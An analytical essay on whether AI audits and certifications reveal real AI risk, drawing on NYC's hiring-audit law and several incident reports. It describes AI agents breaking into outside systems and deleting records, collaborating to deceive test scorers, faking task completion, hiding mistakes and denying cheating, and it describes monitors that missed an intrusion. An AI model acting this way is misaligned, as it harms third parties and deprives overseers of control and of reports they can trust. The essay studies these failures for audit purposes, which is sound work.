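New York City's Local Law 144 provides evidence about audits of AI systems themselves. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use automated tools for hiring or promotion have needed a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias. They must publish the report and post a notice for applicants. According to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, the auditor divides each group's rate by the rate of the highest group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.70, below the 0.80 that auditors commonly treat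 as a warning sign.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports (4.6%) and 13 notices (3.3%).

The numbers don't establish that over 95% of the employers broke the law, because the law leaves employers a lot of discretion to decide whether their tools are covered. An employer without a report might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or might be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell these three cases apart, which is what the paper's title refers to.

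Selection could also affect the published reports. An employer whose audit went badly has a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool, so the published results may look better than the typical tool's. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected all 44 public reports they knew of by early November 2024, which covered 116 audits.

Later official findings strengthen the case that non-compliance is widespread. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city department's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had examined 32 companies and found one compliance problem. State auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, AI Audits USA reports. These problems are unproven, but the gap is large enough that the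 city's single finding is poor evidence of compliance.

According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department struggled most when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or publish an audit, and those are the employers an enforcement agency most needs to find. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees. If that study compares employers with and without audits, it will face the same selection problems.

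### A fair test of ISO 42001

Research on workplace safety is a good model for studying AI certificates. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) examines OHSAS 18001, a management system standard much like the ISO standards for security and AI. The study combines certification records from 1995 to 2016 with official injury data for American workplaces.

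Certified workplaces had fewer injuries than comparable ones even before certification, so selection worked in the opposite direction from Edelman's seals. To separate this from the effect of certification, the researchers matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group. They estimate that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20%. This is encouraging for management standards in general, but the estimate could be distorted if a workplace became safer for some other reason around the time it was certified.

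The same method would be harder to use for ISO 42001. Even early holders such as Amazon have had their certificates for only about two years, which leaves little time for outcomes to change. There is also no official count of AI failures comparable to the injury data. The NIST framework has no certificate, so researchers would also need to define adoption by something they could check, such as whether a company has measured results for its Measure entries.

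For refund agents, researchers could create the missing data themselves. They would recruit firms that plan to seek ISO 42001 certification and similar firms that don't. Outside testers would run the same kinds of hidden attacks on every agent before certification and again a year later, without knowing which firms are certified. The testers should also count the valid refunds each agent refuses, because a firm could stop every forbidden refund by making its agent refuse nearly everyone. Researchers would also need to record each firm's model version and refund limits, since a provider's new model could improve both groups.

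Random assignment would be better still, as in the Gujarat experiment on auditors. A fund could offer to pay for certification at half of the firms, chosen by lottery, and researchers could compare all the firms that received the offer with all those that didn't. Some firms would decline the offer, and some that didn't receive it would pay for certification themselves, which would dilute the measured effect. But a firm's motives would no longer determine its group.

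Such a study could be much smaller than one that counts breaches, because testers can produce hundreds of results per agent. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between firms, and testers try 900 attacks on each agent. If certification halved the success rate, the study would need about 65 firms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, assuming nearly all the firms followed their assignment. Detecting a 20% reduction, like the one for workplace injuries, would take over 400 firms in each group.

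## Incidents and measured model behaviour compared with companies' certificates

Nobody has yet studied whether certified companies do better on average than uncertified ones, so buyers mostly have to judge from individual incidents. One incident can't settle that question, but it can show which control failed and whether an auditor could have noticed.

For each incident, a buyer can ask what happened, whether the company's certificates covered the system involved, which control was relevant, and whether ordinary audit evidence could have revealed the problem.

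An incident at a certified company doesn't by itself show that the audit failed, because neither a SOC 2 opinion nor an ISO certificate guarantees that nothing will go wrong. The audit failed if it missed a problem that a competent examination of the systems in scope would have found.

### Claude models on the open internet

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which involve finding a secret piece of text on a target machine. According to their prompts, they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard for these tests.

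| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. | It kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence against this. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. | It recognised the company as real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. |
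| An internal research model | It broke into outsiders' accounts. | It decided that it was on a replica of the internet, and stopped when it realised its mistake. |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into outsiders' systems after it was unable to abort its task. | Anthropic has not yet analysed this case in the same depth. |

Anthropic's ISO 42001 certificate, announced in January 2025, was probably in force during all four incidents. It would naturally cover testing before release, but it is less clear whether it extends to a test environment that another company built. The same uncertainty applies to Anthropic's ISO 27001 certificate.

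### The open connection

Anthropic initially called the incidents a "failure of operational security", according to TechSpot. The relevant controls are conventional. ISO 27001 has controls on separating networks (A.8.22) and monitoring suppliers (A.5.22), and SOC 2 addresses the same areas under CC6.6 and CC9.2.

The supplier control matters because, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the error was in an outside company's environment. *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, names the company as Irregular, an Israeli start-up, and reports that models from OpenAI and Meta also got out during tests Irregular managed. If each developer's auditor had accepted a contract and a yearly supplier review as evidence, they could all have missed the same open connection.

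An auditor with access to the environment could have found the problem in about a minute by trying to open an outside website from the test machine. Reading a sample of the test records would have been much less likely to reveal it. TechSpot reports that the first three incidents took place in six of 141,006 runs, so a random sample of 25 runs would have had about a 0.1% chance of including any of those six.

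Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases on 30 July, but the search behind it had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic came across them in August and found a fourth case, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. To catch this kind of problem, auditors routinely ask how a company knows that the list it is checking is complete.

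Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been properly isolated. This is a good argument for conventional security audits, since one well-tested network control would have protected every victim. Anthropic now sets requirements that testing partners must meet before they run unreleased models without safeguards. An auditor could ask for proof that each partner has met them, ideally including a record of a failed attempt to reach the internet from the test environment.

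### The evidence that the models explained away

Isolating the test machines would have prevented the harm, but it wouldn't have changed how the models reasoned. This matters because a model can take unauthorised actions even when no network control has failed. In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

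To study the models' reasoning, Anthropic restarted them from points partway through the incidents and edited the evidence they saw. When the evidence showed more clearly that the target was real, Mythos 5 became more likely to mention possible harm but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed individual outputs from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier steps. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real, which suggests that the model was able to interpret the evidence correctly but misread it while pursuing its task.

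Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning". It also found recklessness, meaning the models kept working on the task even when this could do harm. But the models differed. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often after Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model stopped, but this may have been luck, because it carried on in most reruns.

The closest controls are ISO 42001's on verification and validation (A.6.2.4) and the NIST framework's outcome on safety risks (Measure 2.6). Ordinary audit evidence would probably not have revealed the problem. Anthropic tested its models before release, so an auditor who asked for test records would have received them. But Anthropic had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. The auditor could have correctly reported that the testing took place without warning readers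 of the problem.

Anthropic's system cards had already described milder versions of both problems, including a model that reasoned its way into price-fixing in a simulated business. An unusually alert auditor might have asked what the same behaviour would look like in a hacking exercise, but neither framework requires auditors to ask this.

Monitoring records could have misled an auditor. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the target as simulated. An auditor checking whether staff followed up every alert would have found no alert, just as if the model had behaved perfectly. Anthropic's new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, did catch such behaviour reliably.

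Anthropic made a similar mistake in its July report, which attributed the attacks to the models' belief that they were in a simulation. It now says it relied too heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs. Auditors treat staff interviews as weak evidence for much the same reason.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. The newer models took the harmful action only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the lower figure to the real world. Anthropic measured its own models, but it has given METR wide access for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

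### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by the government agency Services Australia. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information.

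Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, which it found in a review of past runs. | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. | 83 |
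| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email. | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability. | 88 |
| 19 September | The news reaches the Prime Minister's office. | 92 |

Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to tell the government (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 92 days, and the government's own handling for the other nine. OpenAI's choice of inbox may have contributed to those nine days. On its public page for such tip-offs, *Report a cyber security system risk*, Services Australia tells people not to use the page for cyber-attacks and sends them to another agency's form.

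OpenAI's ISO 27001 certificate covers its API and the business versions of ChatGPT, so it probably does not cover an internal agent. The breach is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the audit behind the certificate.

One of the two relevant kinds of control would limit what an agent can do online. An auditor could have asked which sites the agent could reach, but a research agent needs broad internet access, so the answer might have looked normal. Records of approved access wouldn't have shown that the agent would start hacking when it couldn't find the data.

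Ordinary audit evidence is much more useful for the second kind, which covers detecting and reporting incidents. An auditor can compare the date OpenAI recorded the incident with the date of its email and find a gap of at least 29 days. The auditor would need a deadline to call this a failure, and that might come from the company's own policy, a contract or a law. The first 54 days are harder to audit, because OpenAI may not have known about the incident, and an auditor who visited in July might have found no record of it.

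The frameworks' notification rules also fit this case poorly. ISO 42001's control on communicating incidents (A.8.4) requires a plan for telling an AI system's users, but Services Australia was not a user of the agent that broke into its server. ISO 27001 requires contact with authorities (A.5.5), but a company could largely meet that control with an up-to-date list of contacts.

According to *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI has since announced how it will report such incidents. If the policy contains deadlines, an auditor could test whether the company meets them. The announcement also disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes or making up data. These are failures of honest reporting, the only safety property missing from all the frameworks' texts.

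Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI rated two of its October disclosures "critical" but took months to discover or disclose them. The outside research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website, according to Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*. An auditor who selects cases from a company's own list of incidents can't examine incidents the company hasn't found.

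### A more conventional breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) reports. For Hugging Face, this was mostly a conventional breach, because a human hacker could have followed the same route.

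Beardslee, in *Episode II*, an article for the security company Securonix, summarises Hugging Face's account of that route. Each step has a familiar control, and an auditor could ask for evidence about it:

| Step | Relevant control | Evidence an auditor could request |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processes uploads. | Secure handling of uploaded files | Results of a test in which someone uploaded hostile datasets |
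| The intruder gained wider control of the underlying machine. | Least privilege (CC6.3) | The permissions of the account that processes uploads |
| It collected credentials for cloud services and internal systems. | Protection of credentials (CC6.1) | A list of the credentials stored on that machine, with their expiry dates |
| It moved into other internal systems. | Separation of networks (A.8.22) | An attempt to connect from one system to another |

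Hugging Face's documentation has described its service as SOC 2 Type 2 certified, which presumably means that it has a Type 2 report. A customer would need that report to see whether the machines that process uploads were in scope and what the auditor tested on them. If they were in scope and the auditor noted no exceptions, the customer would have good reason to ask why the audit found none. There might be an innocent explanation, such as that a weakness first appeared after the period the report covers.

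Some of the weaknesses elsewhere in the attack were also ordinary. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* describes account credentials that anyone could find online and a system that another company's customer had left open without a login. A routine audit could catch both. An ordinary audit would not have found the previously unknown flaw that the models also used in Artifactory, a widely used software tool.

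McKerchar argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that long-established security practices still decide the outcome of such attacks. He writes for Sophos, which sells security products, but the Hugging Face case largely supports him. His argument applies less well to the OpenAI models. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Better passwords at Hugging Face would have kept the models out, but would not have made them less likely to cheat.

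### Two Gemini models and one possible certificate

Incidents are a poor way to compare models because they depend on who happened to leave a connection open and who investigated afterwards. Tests that give every model the same tasks are better. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests that includes how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

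Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In Faisal's example, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated in each scenario, averaged across all 25. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%.

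Suppose Google has one ISO 42001 certificate covering a cloud service that offers both models. The certificate would be equally valid for customers of either model, and it would not show the difference in how often the models cheat. The auditors could have done their job correctly, because they would have examined how Google manages AI rather than how each model behaves.

A buyer should first check that the certificate's scope includes both models, and then check the dates. Gray Swan's report on Neon is dated 18 November 2026, so if the certifier's last visit was in the spring, its auditors probably saw no records about Neon.

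The refund firm's reports might not show the difference either. Suppose the firm moves its agent from Neon to Flash to save money. An engineer requests the change, a colleague approves it, and the agent passes the firm's 500 refund cases. The SOC 2 auditor finds a complete record. But if the firm has told the agent to clear its complaint queue, the new model might do so by marking unanswered complaints as resolved. The 500 cases wouldn't reveal this because they test refund decisions.

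Gray Swan's scores don't show how often either model would cheat in the refund agent, which has different tools and instructions from the tests. An average score also doesn't show how cheating is spread across scenarios. A model would score 8% if it cheated every time in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, or if it cheated 8% of the time in all of them. In the first case, the buyer mainly needs to know whether its own task resembles those two. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which should help.

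With only 25 scenarios, small differences mean little. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the two Gemini models, at 8% and 63%, is far too large to explain this way. Measurement error could also play a part, since Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that people and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting cheating. But a judge would have to be very unreliable to produce that gap between two similar models.

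A government test supports the general finding that leading models cheat, but not the exact rates. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

A low cheating score also doesn't make a model safe in other ways. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting planted instructions, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took the top seven places on cheating. The shop would want both results because its agent reads messages from strangers.

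Gray Swan has a commercial interest in this kind of testing because it sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, is aimed at the kind of company Gray Swan ranks. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it could still be tempted to go easy on customers, or to exaggerate the differences between models so that more developers want its help. It also keeps the test items private, which stops developers from training on them but makes the scores harder for outsiders to check. A buyer choosing between the two Gemini models could rely less on Gray Swan by running a few dozen of its own tasks on both and reading what the agents did.
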